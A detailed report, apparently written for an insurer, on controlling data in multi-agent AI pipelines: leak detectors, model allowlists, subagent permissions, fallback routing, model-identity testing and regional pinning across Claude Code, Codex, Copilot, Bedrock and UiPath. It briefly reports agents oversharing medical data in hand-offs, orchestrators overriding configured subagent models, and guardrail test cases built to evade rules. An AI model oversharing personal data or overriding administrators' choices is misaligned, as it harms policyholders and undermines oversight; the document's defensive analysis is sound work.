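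The 1% is invented, and the share of correct alerts depends heavily on it. If one hand-off per thousand contained forbidden data, only about 2% of the full pipeline's alerts would be correct. If the insurer's agents overshared as often as the older models in AgentLeak, perhaps a third of hand-offs would contain something unnecessary, and about 90% of alerts would be correct, but there would be nearly 69,000 alerts a day. No team could review that many, so the insurer would have to change what its agents send. Before buying a detector, it should have people read a few hundred randomly chosen hand-offs to find out which of these situations it is in.

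The error rates may not carry over to ordinary traffic either. *Comparative Framework Analysis* reports 73% precision and 69% recall for its own guardrail, measured on just 29 cases. Its developers built some of those cases to get past the rules, and they warn that the scores show how the guardrail fails, not how often it would fail on ordinary traffic.

Inspecting fewer hand-offs helps more than slightly improving the detector. If only 5,000 of the 200,000 go to clinics and other outside organisations, and 1% of those are forbidden, the full pipeline would catch about 47 of the 50 and raise about 238 false alarms. Two reviewers could handle that. The insurer also can't take these hand-offs back, so they deserve the attention. For internal hand-offs, the insurer could automatically block those containing exact matches or valid IBANs that don't belong in the message, and only record the rest.

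### Ten hand-offs in one task

A long task may include the same secret in many hand-offs, which makes a detector with 93.4% recall more likely to miss it at least once. Suppose the orchestrator includes the depression diagnosis in ten hand-offs during one claim. If the detector's errors are independent, it catches all ten with probability 0.934¹⁰, or about 0.505. It therefore misses at least one about half the time, and a single miss is enough to disclose the diagnosis to an outside company.

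Errors on the same diagnosis are unlikely to be fully independent. If the agent copies the same sentence into all ten messages, the detector will probably catch all of them or none. If it always did so, it would miss something in only 6.6% of such tasks, but in those tasks it would miss all ten messages. The real share of tasks with at least one miss probably lies between 6.6% and 50%, and would be closer to 50% if the agent varied its wording.

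Repetition also makes a weak detector more useful for finding faulty agents. If errors are independent, pattern matching and entity recognition, which catch only 18% of individual hand-offs, would flag at least one of the ten in 86% of such tasks. That figure could be as low as 18% if one diagnosis appears in the same words each time. A flag that arrives after the sixth message is too late to protect the first five, but it can lead someone to the instruction that makes the orchestrator attach the whole medical history. Correcting that instruction protects the next policyholder.

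## What can routing rules guarantee about which model gets the work?

A routing rule only has to compare a model's name with a list, which ordinary software can do without mistakes. Catching a leaked diagnosis is harder, because a detector has to recognise it in whatever words the agent chooses. If the insurer's gateway holds all the provider keys, it can refuse every request that names an unlisted model. The rule is a safety property in Schneider's terms, so a monitor can enforce it fully.

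Routing rules can guarantee only which model a request names, and another model might still answer it. The rules also cover only requests that pass through the gateway, and Copilot's calls to Claude don't.

### A small policy for the insurer

An allowlist of models also has to specify who runs them. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code can reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. If the insurer's list contained only "Claude", the insurer would be approving all four companies.

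The insurer could use a table like this one:

| Data in the context | Permitted models | Further delegation | If the model is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data, such as blank forms | Any model from the four approved providers | Two layers | Use another approved model |
| Names, addresses and policy numbers | The main provider's large and small models; Claude in Copilot | One layer | Use another model in this row |
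| Invoices, diagnoses and surgeons' reports | The same two models in fixed versions; Claude in Copilot for letters | One layer, same provider | Try the other fixed version, then wait |
| Psychiatric and genetic records | The large model in one fixed version | None | Give the work to a person |

If parts of the context fit different rows, the strictest of those rows applies to the whole request. The insurer should choose the row based on where the data came from rather than the orchestrator's description of the job, so anything from the claims archive counts as health data.

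The gateway also has to apply the table to every request, not just the first, because a subagent may start with a blank form and open the surgeon's report later.

The gateway can't enforce the Copilot entries, which depend on Microsoft's settings. No row covers the clinic's scheduling agent, because the clinic chooses the agent's model, so the insurer can only limit what it sends to that agent.

### Fixed versions

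Many programs let users pick a model by an alias, a short name that points to whichever release the vendor currently recommends. In Claude Code, "opus" means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, and Anthropic changes these meanings over time. An allowlist entry can also permit releases it doesn't name. For example, "claude-opus-5" has permitted Opus 5.5 since Claude Code first supported that release.

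Administrators can now require exact matches or block particular models. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.283 ignore both settings, so Anthropic advises also setting a minimum version.

Versions matter for data because the insurer's tests apply only to the release it tested. In AgentLeak, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differed greatly in what their final outputs leaked, although their names differ by one word. Contract terms can also change with a release. GitHub never enables Claude Fable 5 by default in Copilot, its coding assistant, because GitHub's data retention agreement doesn't cover that model.

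### Can an administrator fix a subagent's model?

In Claude Code, an administrator can make all subagents use one model, with two exceptions, by naming the model and turning on a second setting that enforces it. Normally, the orchestrator's choice of model overrides the one in the subagent's definition file. With the second setting on, according to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores any model named in the definition files, and the orchestrator can no longer pass a model when it starts a subagent. Forks still run on the parent conversation's model, as do some packaged instructions that run as subagents.

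If an administrator sets only an allowlist, Claude Code replaces a blocked subagent model with a permitted one instead of refusing the job. The data stays with permitted models, but the substitute may cost more than the original choice. A warning about the swap is guaranteed only in interactive sessions, so an unattended claims agent could run on the substitute for weeks without anyone having chosen it.

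OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives administrators less control over models. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. The requirements it lists cover settings such as approvals, file access, web search and tool servers, but not the choice of model. A company that wants to restrict Codex to certain models should therefore do so at the gateway.

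Users can set a Codex subagent's model in a personal or project file. If they don't, OpenAI's *Subagents* explained in the spring, Codex can choose the model and may favour a smaller one for fast scans. After the GPT-5.6 release in the summer, a user complained in the OpenAI forum post *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* that subagents now inherited the parent's model. One forum post isn't strong evidence, but it is a good reason to check the logs after each update.

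GitHub lets a company's administrator choose a baseline set of Copilot models for everyone and grant extra models to particular teams. GitHub introduced this feature in July (*Enterprise teams model policy targeting in public preview*, 2026). Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization* describes a similar system based on roles. An employee with several roles can use every model that any of them grants, so adding someone to a new group can widen their access without anyone noticing.

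These settings depend on the person, not the data, so the insurer can't use any of them to implement its table. A claims handler with access to five models can use all five on a psychiatric file. To apply rules by data class, the insurer needs its gateway or a separate installation for each class.

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running models, an agent's builder assigns it a named deployment of one model, and an administrator can restrict which models anyone may deploy. Foundry also offers a router that picks a model from a pool for each request. An insurer that used the router would have to approve every model in the pool. Databricks offers a supervisor agent that can coordinate up to 50 agents and tools. The company advertises control over which subagents a user's request may reach, but this doesn't control which model each subagent uses.

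### Defaults that get around the list

A rule that names only the main model often leaves gaps. For example, with an ordinary allowlist in Claude Code, a user can still pick "Default" and get whatever model Anthropic assigns to that type of account, even if that model isn't on the list. The administrator has to turn on another setting to prevent this.

Some background jobs run on Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model family. Administrators can't disable Haiku in Anthropic's console, because Anthropic keeps it available so that every employee has at least one working model. To keep it away from psychiatric records, an administrator would have to block it in Claude Code's managed settings, which moves those background jobs to the session's main model.

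Claude Code can also use a model to judge whether an agent's action is safe. If the list excludes the usual judge, Claude Code uses another model. In one documented case, when the main model is Fable and the company connects through a provider other than Anthropic, Claude Code picks that substitute without checking the list.

Copilot has had a similar gap. When GitHub added a model menu to its coding agent in February, it offered an automatic option and seven specific models. If an administrator had enabled none of them, the menu disappeared and the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). Administrators therefore could not block the agent by leaving every box empty.

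Employees can get access to a new model without anyone at their company approving it. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes a company-wide default that applies to any model an administrator has never configured, including every new one. If that default is "on", employees get new models on the day GitHub makes them generally available, except for open-weight models and those that require data retention, which GitHub holds back. GitHub's *Enterprises can default to auto model selection* (2026) describes how companies can also make automatic selection the starting point for new conversations. A company that does this has to be content with every model it has enabled.

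An orchestrator can also override a model preference, because the preference only sets a default. A user of the coding tool Cursor had set a model for the subagent that searches code, but the orchestrator specified GPT-5.6 Sol in its call, and Cursor used that model instead. Cursor's reply in *Wrong subagent model chosen automatically* called this a known issue and recommended disabling the unwanted model, because orchestrators can't choose a disabled model. This is sound advice for other products too, since a block applies no matter which component chooses the model.

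Restrictions from Anthropic's console apply to people who sign in, but not to service keys that belong to the whole organisation. An unattended claims agent may well use one of those keys, so it could keep sending invoices to a model that the insurer had switched off and removed from every employee's menu.

Anthropic's two guides also contradict each other on whether a managed settings file on an employee's computer applies to Claude Code inside the desktop app. The insurer should request a forbidden model from each product it uses and check whether the product blocks the request.

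### Permissions and further delegation

A subagent should never have more access than the agent that started it. If *P* is the set of permissions the orchestrator has and *T* is the set its subagent needs for the job, the subagent should get *P* ∩ *T*, the permissions in both. If every hand-off follows this rule, access can't grow along a chain of agents.

Products follow it only partly. Claude Code's subagents inherit the main conversation's tools and permission rules. A subagent's definition file can narrow its tools, but it can also connect the subagent to tool servers that the main conversation can't use, although central restrictions on servers still apply. If the main conversation runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, its subagents do too, even if their definition files specify a stricter mode. When an employee answers a background subagent's request with "allow for the rest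 of the session", the permission also covers the main conversation.

Databricks ties access to the person who made the request. The supervisor ends the conversation if that person may use none of the subagents, and otherwise avoids the ones they may not use. At the insurer, a clerk without access to psychiatric files couldn't get them by asking an agent that has access. Lens' *Subagents*, the documentation for a tool that manages server clusters, describes a third design in which each subagent has its own login, memory and audit trail. An investigator can then tell which agent acted, but the subagents have full tool access, so separate identities don't by themselves limit what each subagent can do.

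Limits on further delegation are easier to enforce because software only has to count layers. Lens allows one layer of subagents. OpenAI documents the same default for Codex and warns that deeper nesting makes costs harder to predict. Claude Code allows three layers unless an administrator lowers the number. If each agent starts three others, one layer means three recipients and three layers mean 39 (3 + 9 + 27). A Claude Code subagent at the limit does the work itself, so a strict limit should seldom stop a job. But the count covers only subagents that the program starts, not a translation tool with a model inside it or whatever the clinic's agent does with the request.

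### When the permitted model is unavailable

Refusing to use an unapproved model protects the data but delays the claim. If the permitted model were down 0.5% of the time, about 1,000 of the insurer's 200,000 daily hand-offs would have to wait. If a second permitted model failed just as often and independently, both would be down together 0.0025% of the time, and only about five hand-offs a day would wait. Two models from one provider often fail together, so the real number would be higher. A second approved model would still remove much of the pressure to use an unapproved one.

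When a model is overloaded or unavailable, Claude Code can try up to three substitutes in order, for subagents as well as the main conversation. It drops any substitute that isn't on the allowlist. If the insurer's gateway switches models instead, it should check the data table again after each switch, since a model approved for names and addresses may not be approved for invoices.

Safety filters can also trigger a change of model, even when the first model is available. Several Claude models have these filters, which most often flag material about cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flags a biology request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, Claude Code by default repeats the request on Opus 5. A surgeon's report could conceivably trigger this. If Opus 5 isn't on the list, the request is refused. The insurer should decide beforehand which outcome it wants.

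The rules can also fail to apply. Codex fetches centrally managed requirements when an employee signs in. If the fetch fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex runs without them. Installing the requirements as a file on each machine avoids this. In Claude Code, the setting that extends the allowlist to the Default option stops working if no entry on the list matches an available model, and the only warning appears in a debugging log. For health data, the gateway should refuse all requests when it can't load its rules.

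### Is the named model the one that answers?

A provider could accept a request for one model and run another, or run a compressed copy that costs less. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Answers to the same prompt vary, so the test compares the distribution of answers from the service with the distribution from the trusted copy.

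It needs a score *k*(*a*, *b*) for how similar two answers are, such as how often they have the same character in the same position. With *x* and *x′* drawn from *P*, and *y* and *y′* from *Q*, the squared "maximum mean discrepancy" is

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average. If the service runs the same model in the same way, an answer from the service and one from the copy are on average as alike as two answers from the copy, and the result is zero. Chance can produce a small positive value in a sample, so the tester shuffles the labels "service" and "copy" many times and counts how often the shuffled data gives a value at least as large.

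With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that Meta had released. Compression, a software fault or an undisclosed setting could explain such a difference, so the result doesn't show that 11 companies cheated.

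Partial substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose a service sends a share *q* of its requests to another model, perhaps only at busy times. MMD² then falls to *q*² times its value for full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 1/*q*² times as many answers. If the service diverts a tenth of its requests, the tester needs about 1,000 answers per prompt instead of ten.

Later audits had similar results. Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on the text of answers have trouble detecting compressed models and occasional substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, and nearly half of its identity checks failed. The insurer is probably much safer buying from a model's maker or a large cloud company than from a reseller. The risk from resellers is another reason not to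 let an agent find its own provider.

Closed models pose a further problem because the insurer has no trusted copy of Claude or GPT to compare against. It can save the model's answers to a test on the day it approves the model, then repeat the test each month. This would reveal a change but would not prove which model it had originally approved.

The most serious weakness of these tests for data control is that they identify the model but not the company running it. If a reseller passes the insurer's invoices to an undisclosed host that runs the right model, the answers will still match. The test may also fail when the main provider runs a compressed copy on its usual servers, even though no new company has received the data. Only contracts, audits and technical evidence about the servers address who holds the data.

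A model's name can also be correct without showing what the model was built from. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed the connection after a developer found Kimi's name in a model identifier, and Moonshot said the use was licensed. Customers got the model they asked for, and building on Chinese weights doesn't send any data to China. But a company that had banned Kimi because of its origin, or that tested every base model it used, couldn't have applied its rule to Composer 2 without knowing about the connection. The insurer should ask suppliers which model a product builds on and require them to give notice if that changes.

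### Hardware attestation

Some processors can supply evidence about what a server is running. Each contains a secret signing key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The processor computes a hash of the software the server loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The insurer sends a random number so that the server can't reuse an old reply. The processor signs the number together with the hash, and the insurer checks the signature. If the software also hashes the model's weights before loading them and includes that hash in the signed reply, the insurer can identify the exact weights file.

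Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones, uses attestation so that the phone sends data only to servers whose software matches an entry in a public log.

Checking the model file's hash gives stronger evidence than any comparison of answers, because it applies to the particular server that receives the request and doesn't depend on a sample. For an open-weight model, the insurer can compute the expected hash from the published file. For a closed model, it has to rely on a hash from the provider. A match then proves that today's file is the one the provider named, but doesn't show how the provider trained it.

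Attestation also doesn't prove that the software behaves well. A program with the expected hash could still copy each invoice to another company, so someone has to read the program or trust an auditor who has. In 2025 researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could forge attestations for several widely used processors. The insurer would therefore still rely on the data centre's locks and staff. The insurer can use attestation only where a provider offers it, and the clinic's agent doesn't provide any.

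### What strict lists cost

Fixed versions go out of date. In *Subagents are spawned with old models (opus 4.5, sonnet 4.5)*, a Cursor user asked why subagents kept running on old models. It happened because their definition files named those models and nobody had updated them. An insurer that takes three months to approve each release will always be at least three months behind, and in 2026 that means noticeably less capable models. Running the same tests on each new version, including tests of what the agent tells other agents, could cut the delay to days.

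Forbidding small models can be expensive. If subagents do 80% of the work and a small model costs a fifth as much as the large one, using the small model for subagents cuts the total cost to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of what the large model alone would cost, so banning it would nearly triple the bill. *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a user whose Codex session started seven subagents on the same expensive model and consumed 380.9 million tokens, the word fragments providers charge for. That is one extreme anecdote, and cheaper subagents don't guarantee a saving, since delegation generally raised costs in Ding and colleagues' tests.

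The choice of delegate affects safety as well as data, so the cheapest permitted model isn't necessarily the right one. Wang and Mannby (2026) found in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that a weaker subagent can lower the safety of the whole system. The insurer should therefore approve a small model for particular jobs, such as extracting billing codes, rather than for everything the larger model in the same family may do.

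Unapproved workarounds are the hardest drawback to measure. The Codex user who could no longer assign models to subagents went back to copying and pasting text between separate sessions. If a claims handler pasted a surgeon's report into a personal account on a home computer, the hand-off would bypass the gateway and leave no record at the insurer. A strict list works better if employees can ask for an exception and get an answer the same day. The insurer can grant exceptions more freely for jobs without personal data, which gives employees fewer reasons to go around the rules that protect medical records.

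## Can data be kept in one region when inference is routed?

Even if the insurer picks an approved model from an approved company, the model may run on the wrong continent, because providers often send requests to wherever they have free processors. Regional pinning, which restricts inference to machines in a named place, works only if every component that chooses a machine follows the restriction. For the invoice job, the insurer's gateway chooses an address with geographic limits attached, and the cloud provider's software picks a data centre within those limits.

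### Region settings on Azure and Amazon Bedrock

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the deployment type determines where data can be processed. A standard deployment runs the model in one region, such as Frankfurt. A data zone deployment can use any Azure region in a group of countries, such as the EU, and a global deployment can use any region worldwide where Microsoft runs the model. Stored data stays in the geography the customer chose, even with a global deployment, so Azure could store an invoice in Germany and process it in Texas. Developers have a good reason to choose global deployments, because they tend to get new models first and have higher usage limits.

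Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is its promise to store and process European customers' data in the EU and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). In the boundary's change log, Microsoft warned in July 2024 that global deployments may process customer data outside the boundary, and in December 2024 that data zone deployments may cause customer data to be *stored* outside it. The insurer should ask Microsoft what the December warning covers before treating an EU data zone as equivalent to the boundary.

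Most of the log's entries from 2023 and 2024 record older services, such as Teams and SharePoint, ending their exceptions. AI services have mostly added exceptions, with new ones for Azure's model deployments in 2024, Claude in January 2026 and Copilot in April 2026.

An administrator can use Azure's policy tool to forbid global deployments. The tool blocks a deployment when someone tries to create or change it, so the insurer also has to find and remove any existing global deployments.

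On Amazon Bedrock, a customer can call a model in one region or use an "inference profile", which lists the regions that may handle the request. According to Amazon's documentation, a profile whose name starts with "eu." routes requests among European regions, while one that starts with "global." can use Amazon's commercial regions worldwide. Stored data stays in the region where the call began, but prompts and answers can move to other regions in the profile during inference. Many newer models are available only through a profile, so a customer that must keep inference in Frankfurt may have to use an older model.

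A company can set a policy that limits all its Amazon accounts to a list of permitted regions. Amazon warns that a request through a European profile can fail if the policy blocks even one of the profile's regions. Adding the missing European regions to the list is enough to fix this error, so the company doesn't need to lift the restriction altogether. For a global profile, Amazon gives the requested region as "unspecified", and a policy can deny requests with that value.

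A region setting may also apply to the customer's account rather than the machine running the model. Sondre (2026), a user of Microsoft's support forum, wrote in April that Claude in Microsoft Foundry ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, whichever Azure region the customer had selected. Sondre quoted the documentation for one Anthropic product, in which Anthropic limited its data-residency statements to Bedrock and Google's Vertex and said equivalent guarantees for Foundry were coming. This may have changed, but the insurer should find out who runs the model's servers before relying on the region shown in a menu.

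### Products that send requests elsewhere

Software suppliers add another layer of routing. UiPath sells tools for automating office work, and its agents can use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through several clouds. UiPath's *Test Cloud admin guide* distinguishes the region where a customer's data is stored from the region where the model runs. If a model isn't available in the customer's region, UiPath sends the request to a region that has it and returns the answer.

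The guide lists where each model's requests are sent. Of the 30 entries for agents in everyday use, 26 keep an EU customer's requests in the EU. GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash run in the US, and two entries for Gemini Pro previews are marked "GLOBAL", which means the vendor picks the region and UiPath guarantees none. An EU customer who switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would have moved its inference to the US, and switching to GPT-5.4 would have moved it back. A British customer who upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have moved its inference from the EU to the US.

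An agent can also run in a different region in testing than in live use. For an Australian customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs in Australia when a developer tries out an agent in UiPath's playground, but in the United States once the agent is in use. The insurer should therefore check the region in the live system after each change of model.

UiPath's rerouting is at least predictable, because it depends on whether a local service exists, not on how busy that service is. If a call to an available local model fails, the customer has to try again. UiPath also doesn't offer global deployments to customers for whom strict residency rules are enforced.

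### Claude in Copilot

When Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot, in September 2025, customers used it under Anthropic's own terms. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying then that its data processing agreement, residency commitments and audit requirements did not apply to Anthropic's services. A German company could keep all its documents in Microsoft's European data centres and still lose those protections for any text it gave to Claude.

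On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor. Microsoft's contract terms then covered Claude, but Microsoft still excluded it from the EU Data Boundary and from commitments to process data in a particular country. Berry noted in *Data Risks* (2026) that the data still went to Anthropic's data centres, mostly on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, but turned it on for most commercial customers elsewhere. European companies that had accepted Anthropic's earlier terms had to opt in again.

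In spring 2026 Microsoft added the separate setting for its office programs. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that the setting would be on from 4 May, that processing would take place outside the boundary, and that support for Word would follow in the summer. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* points out that two otherwise identical companies could have different settings because the default depended on when an account was created. For older accounts, Microsoft published no general default and referred administrators to the notices in their own admin centres.

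The relationship between this setting and the main one is unclear. Microsoft described the two as separate, but also wrote that nobody could use Claude unless Anthropic was enabled as a subprocessor. Everywan takes this to mean that the main setting appears to control the other. In November, though, Topedia Blog described "All users for Microsoft 365 apps only" as one of the choices within the main setting, so the office setting was probably a way to enable Anthropic for those apps alone. If so, a company could have used Claude in Excel without approving it for the rest of Copilot.

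The move Lamanna announced in November would end the exclusion from the boundary. It was to start in early December, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). When the default changed on 9 December, companies that had limited Claude to the office programs would also move to "All users", which allows Claude throughout Copilot, unless they chose another setting first.

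As of 5 December, Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed that processing has moved. If it enabled Claude for the insurer on 9 December but did not finish the move until the 31st, Claude could process decision letters outside the boundary for three weeks. Microsoft may well time the two changes to avoid this, but the insurer would do better to select "No users" now and turn Claude on once Microsoft confirms the move in writing.

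The default changes in Britain on the same day, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic still processes British customers' data in the United States and that the European data boundary doesn't cover the UK. A company with offices in Munich and London could therefore have Claude on in both, with letters from Munich processed in Europe and letters from London processed in the United States.

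Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are outside these arrangements. Anthropic keeps data from both as a condition of use, so Microsoft leaves them off by default everywhere and its customer agreement doesn't cover them. According to Everywan, Anthropic keeps most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and content flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years. An administrator who enables these models for their better performance also accepts a different contract and a different storage location.

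### Flex routing

Microsoft also sends some Copilot requests abroad at times of peak demand, a practice it calls flex routing. Since 17 April 2026, inference for EU and EFTA customers can run in the United States, Canada or Australia at those times. Microsoft had promised "end-to-end AI data-processing in Europe" in an earlier announcement about its cloud services. The flex routing setting applies to Copilot's models generally, so turning Claude off doesn't prevent it.

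A request can contain much more than the employee typed. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* explains that Copilot looks up relevant emails and files before inference starts and sends them to the model with the question. If a claims handler asks for a short letter about a knee operation, Copilot may also send the surgeon's report. Microsoft says it encrypts the data in transit and at rest, but the model abroad still needs readable text. Most stored data stays in Europe, although Microsoft may store some pseudonymised data elsewhere, with codes in place of names or other identifiers. The GDPR still treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

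Reports about the default setting conflict. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* reproduces a notice saying that flex routing is on by default. ITdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reports that Microsoft had partly reversed its decision and would ask customers to opt in. Both are partly right, because Microsoft sent out two different notices. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* explains that large companies, schools and public bodies might have it off by default, depending on how Microsoft classified them. This fits Microsoft's own page, which gives a firm default only for new accounts and refers older customers to their notices:

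| EU or EFTA customer | Flex routing by default |
|---|---|
| Account created after 25 March 2026 | On |
| Older account that received notice MC1269223 | On from 17 April 2026 |
| Older account that received notice MC1269219 | Off |
| Customer that has bought Multi-Geo | No setting available |

ITdaily's version is therefore too broad. The insurer is large and has probably used Microsoft's software for years, so its default is probably off, but it can confirm that only by checking its admin centre.

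The last row concerns Multi-Geo, which lets a company store data in several parts of the world. Everywan quotes Microsoft's documentation as excluding Multi-Geo customers from the EU Data Boundary altogether, so a missing switch doesn't mean that the company's data stays in the EU. If the insurer once bought Multi-Geo for a foreign subsidiary, it would be outside the boundary, which is a bigger problem than flex routing.

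Two admin centres control flex routing, one for Microsoft 365 and one for the Power Platform, which includes agents built in Copilot Studio. Switching it off in the Microsoft 365 centre also switches it off in the Power Platform centre and locks the setting there. A company that allows flex routing for office work but not for its own agents has to check both settings.

### What the insurer has to get right

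To keep the invoice and the letter in Europe, the insurer needs all of the following to be right at the same time:

| Job | Requirement | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The gateway calls a single-region or EU deployment | Inference may run on any continent |
| Invoice | Every fallback model has an EU deployment too | Requests leave when the first model is down |
| Invoice | The network exit blocks calls that bypass the gateway | A subagent or tool can reach a service elsewhere |
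| Letter | The account's sign-up country is in the EU or EFTA, and the insurer has no Multi-Geo | The EU Data Boundary doesn't apply |
| Letter | Claude is off until Microsoft confirms the move | Claude may process the letter outside the boundary |
| Letter | Claude models with data retention are off | Anthropic stores the text under other terms |
| Letter | Flex routing is off | Inference may run in the US, Canada or Australia at busy times |
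| Both | Logs stay in Europe, and nobody outside can open them | Staff abroad can read the text after inference |

The insurer has no region setting for the scan. It can ask the clinic to commit to a region by contract, or leave the diagnosis out of the request.

The table doesn't quite guarantee that data stays in the EEA, because Microsoft's boundary includes Switzerland, which is outside the EEA. The European Commission has found that Swiss law protects data adequately, so sending data there is lawful, but it would break a promise to policyholders that their data never leaves the EEA.

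Without flex routing, Copilot may be slower at busy times, and certain Copilot features don't work without Claude. For an insurer handling surgeons' reports, keeping data in one region matters more than getting a letter written quickly. A marketing department with no personal data in its documents could reasonably decide otherwise.

A wrong setting can send every request abroad. Load-based routing sends only some, but the more hand-offs a task involves, the more likely it is that at least one leaves the region. Suppose 2% of hand-offs run outside Europe and a claim involves ten. If each is routed independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At the insurer's 200,000 hand-offs a day, 4,000 would run outside Europe.

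Calls that move because of peak load are not independent, however. The ten hand-offs for one claim may happen within a few minutes, so they usually meet the same conditions. The next table keeps the average at 2% and assumes that each task falls entirely inside or outside a busy period:

| When calls go abroad | Tasks with at least one call abroad | Average calls abroad in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
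| Evenly and independently | 18% | 1.1 |
| In busy periods with a tenth of all tasks, when 20% of calls leave | 9% | 2.2 |
| In busy periods with 2% of all tasks, when every call leaves | 2% | 10 |

When the calls sent abroad are clustered, most policyholders are unaffected, but more of each affected policyholder's file is exposed. The average share of calls sent abroad can also mislead the insurer, because its employees probably work during the same busy hours as everyone else in Europe. If 10% of calls go abroad on a busy Tuesday morning, about 65% of that morning's ten-step tasks will send some data abroad (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A sample taken on a Sunday might not include any calls sent abroad.

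### How misplaced data comes to light

In the best-known European cases, complaints, regulators and the companies themselves revealed where data was going, often after several years. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States without adequate protection. The dispute began with a 2013 complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million over transfers of drivers' data to the United States, after more than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation.

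Meta and Uber were fined over the legal basis for their transfers and had not promised to keep this data in Europe, so their fines are little evidence of how often residency promises fail. The Irish regulator's TikTok decision, announced in May 2025, is more relevant. The regulator fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for failing to show that Europeans' data had equivalent protection when staff in China opened it remotely, and €45 million was for telling users too little about those transfers. The data was stored on servers outside China, so a list of storage locations would not have shown the access from China.

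Throughout the inquiry, which began in September 2021, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it reported that this was wrong, because it had discovered in February that a limited amount of the data had been on Chinese servers. TikTok said it had since deleted that data. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025. TikTok appealed against the first decision, and the Irish High Court suspended the order to stop the transfers while the appeal was pending.

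The regulator had asked about these transfers for more than three years without learning of the Chinese servers. An insurer is unlikely to do better with an annual questionnaire. TikTok is far more complicated than one model deployment, so such a mistake is easier to make there, but a cloud provider's routing isn't simple either.

South Korea's case against DeepSeek more closely resembles an agent's hand-off. In April 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that when the Chinese company launched its chatbot in the country, it sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve its service, and stopped sending it prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had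 already transferred. Users knew they were giving their text to DeepSeek, but could not tell from the chatbot's answers that another company had also received it.

The discovery came within months, partly because the commission analysed the app's traffic. Traffic analysis works when the data leaves from a phone or computer the investigator controls. But if a provider in Frankfurt passes a prompt to another company, the traffic starts inside the provider's network, where neither the insurer nor an outside researcher can monitor it.

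Keeping data in one region also doesn't protect it from an order to the company that holds it. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He was describing a legal possibility that even perfect regional pinning would not remove, so his answer is not evidence that Microsoft broke a residency promise.

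### Testing where inference ran

An audit gives the insurer evidence it can't collect from outside. An auditor can read the provider's routing configuration, interview engineers and check which region handled each request in a sample. If 2% of requests went abroad at random, a sample of about 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% did, the auditor would need about 3,000. The sample must cover busy periods, and it depends on records that the provider's own software wrote.

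Auditors can often learn more from checking the design than from sampling. If the European service has no network connection to American model servers, requests can't run on those servers, however busy the service gets. The auditor can confirm that no connection exists on the day of the visit and review how the provider controls later changes. A general security certificate may not cover location, so the insurer should read the scope of the auditor's report before accepting it as proof.

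When Bedrock handles a request in another region, Amazon's audit log records which one. Between audits, the insurer can automatically check every entry and raise an alarm if a region is not on its approved list. This should catch a developer who used a global profile by mistake, which is probably the most likely error. The log is less reliable for detecting Amazon's own errors, because Amazon's software both routes the request and writes the entry.

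For Copilot, the insurer should also read Microsoft's change notices. Everywan recommends assigning this to a named person for about an hour a month. Someone doing this would have caught both Copilot changes before they took effect.

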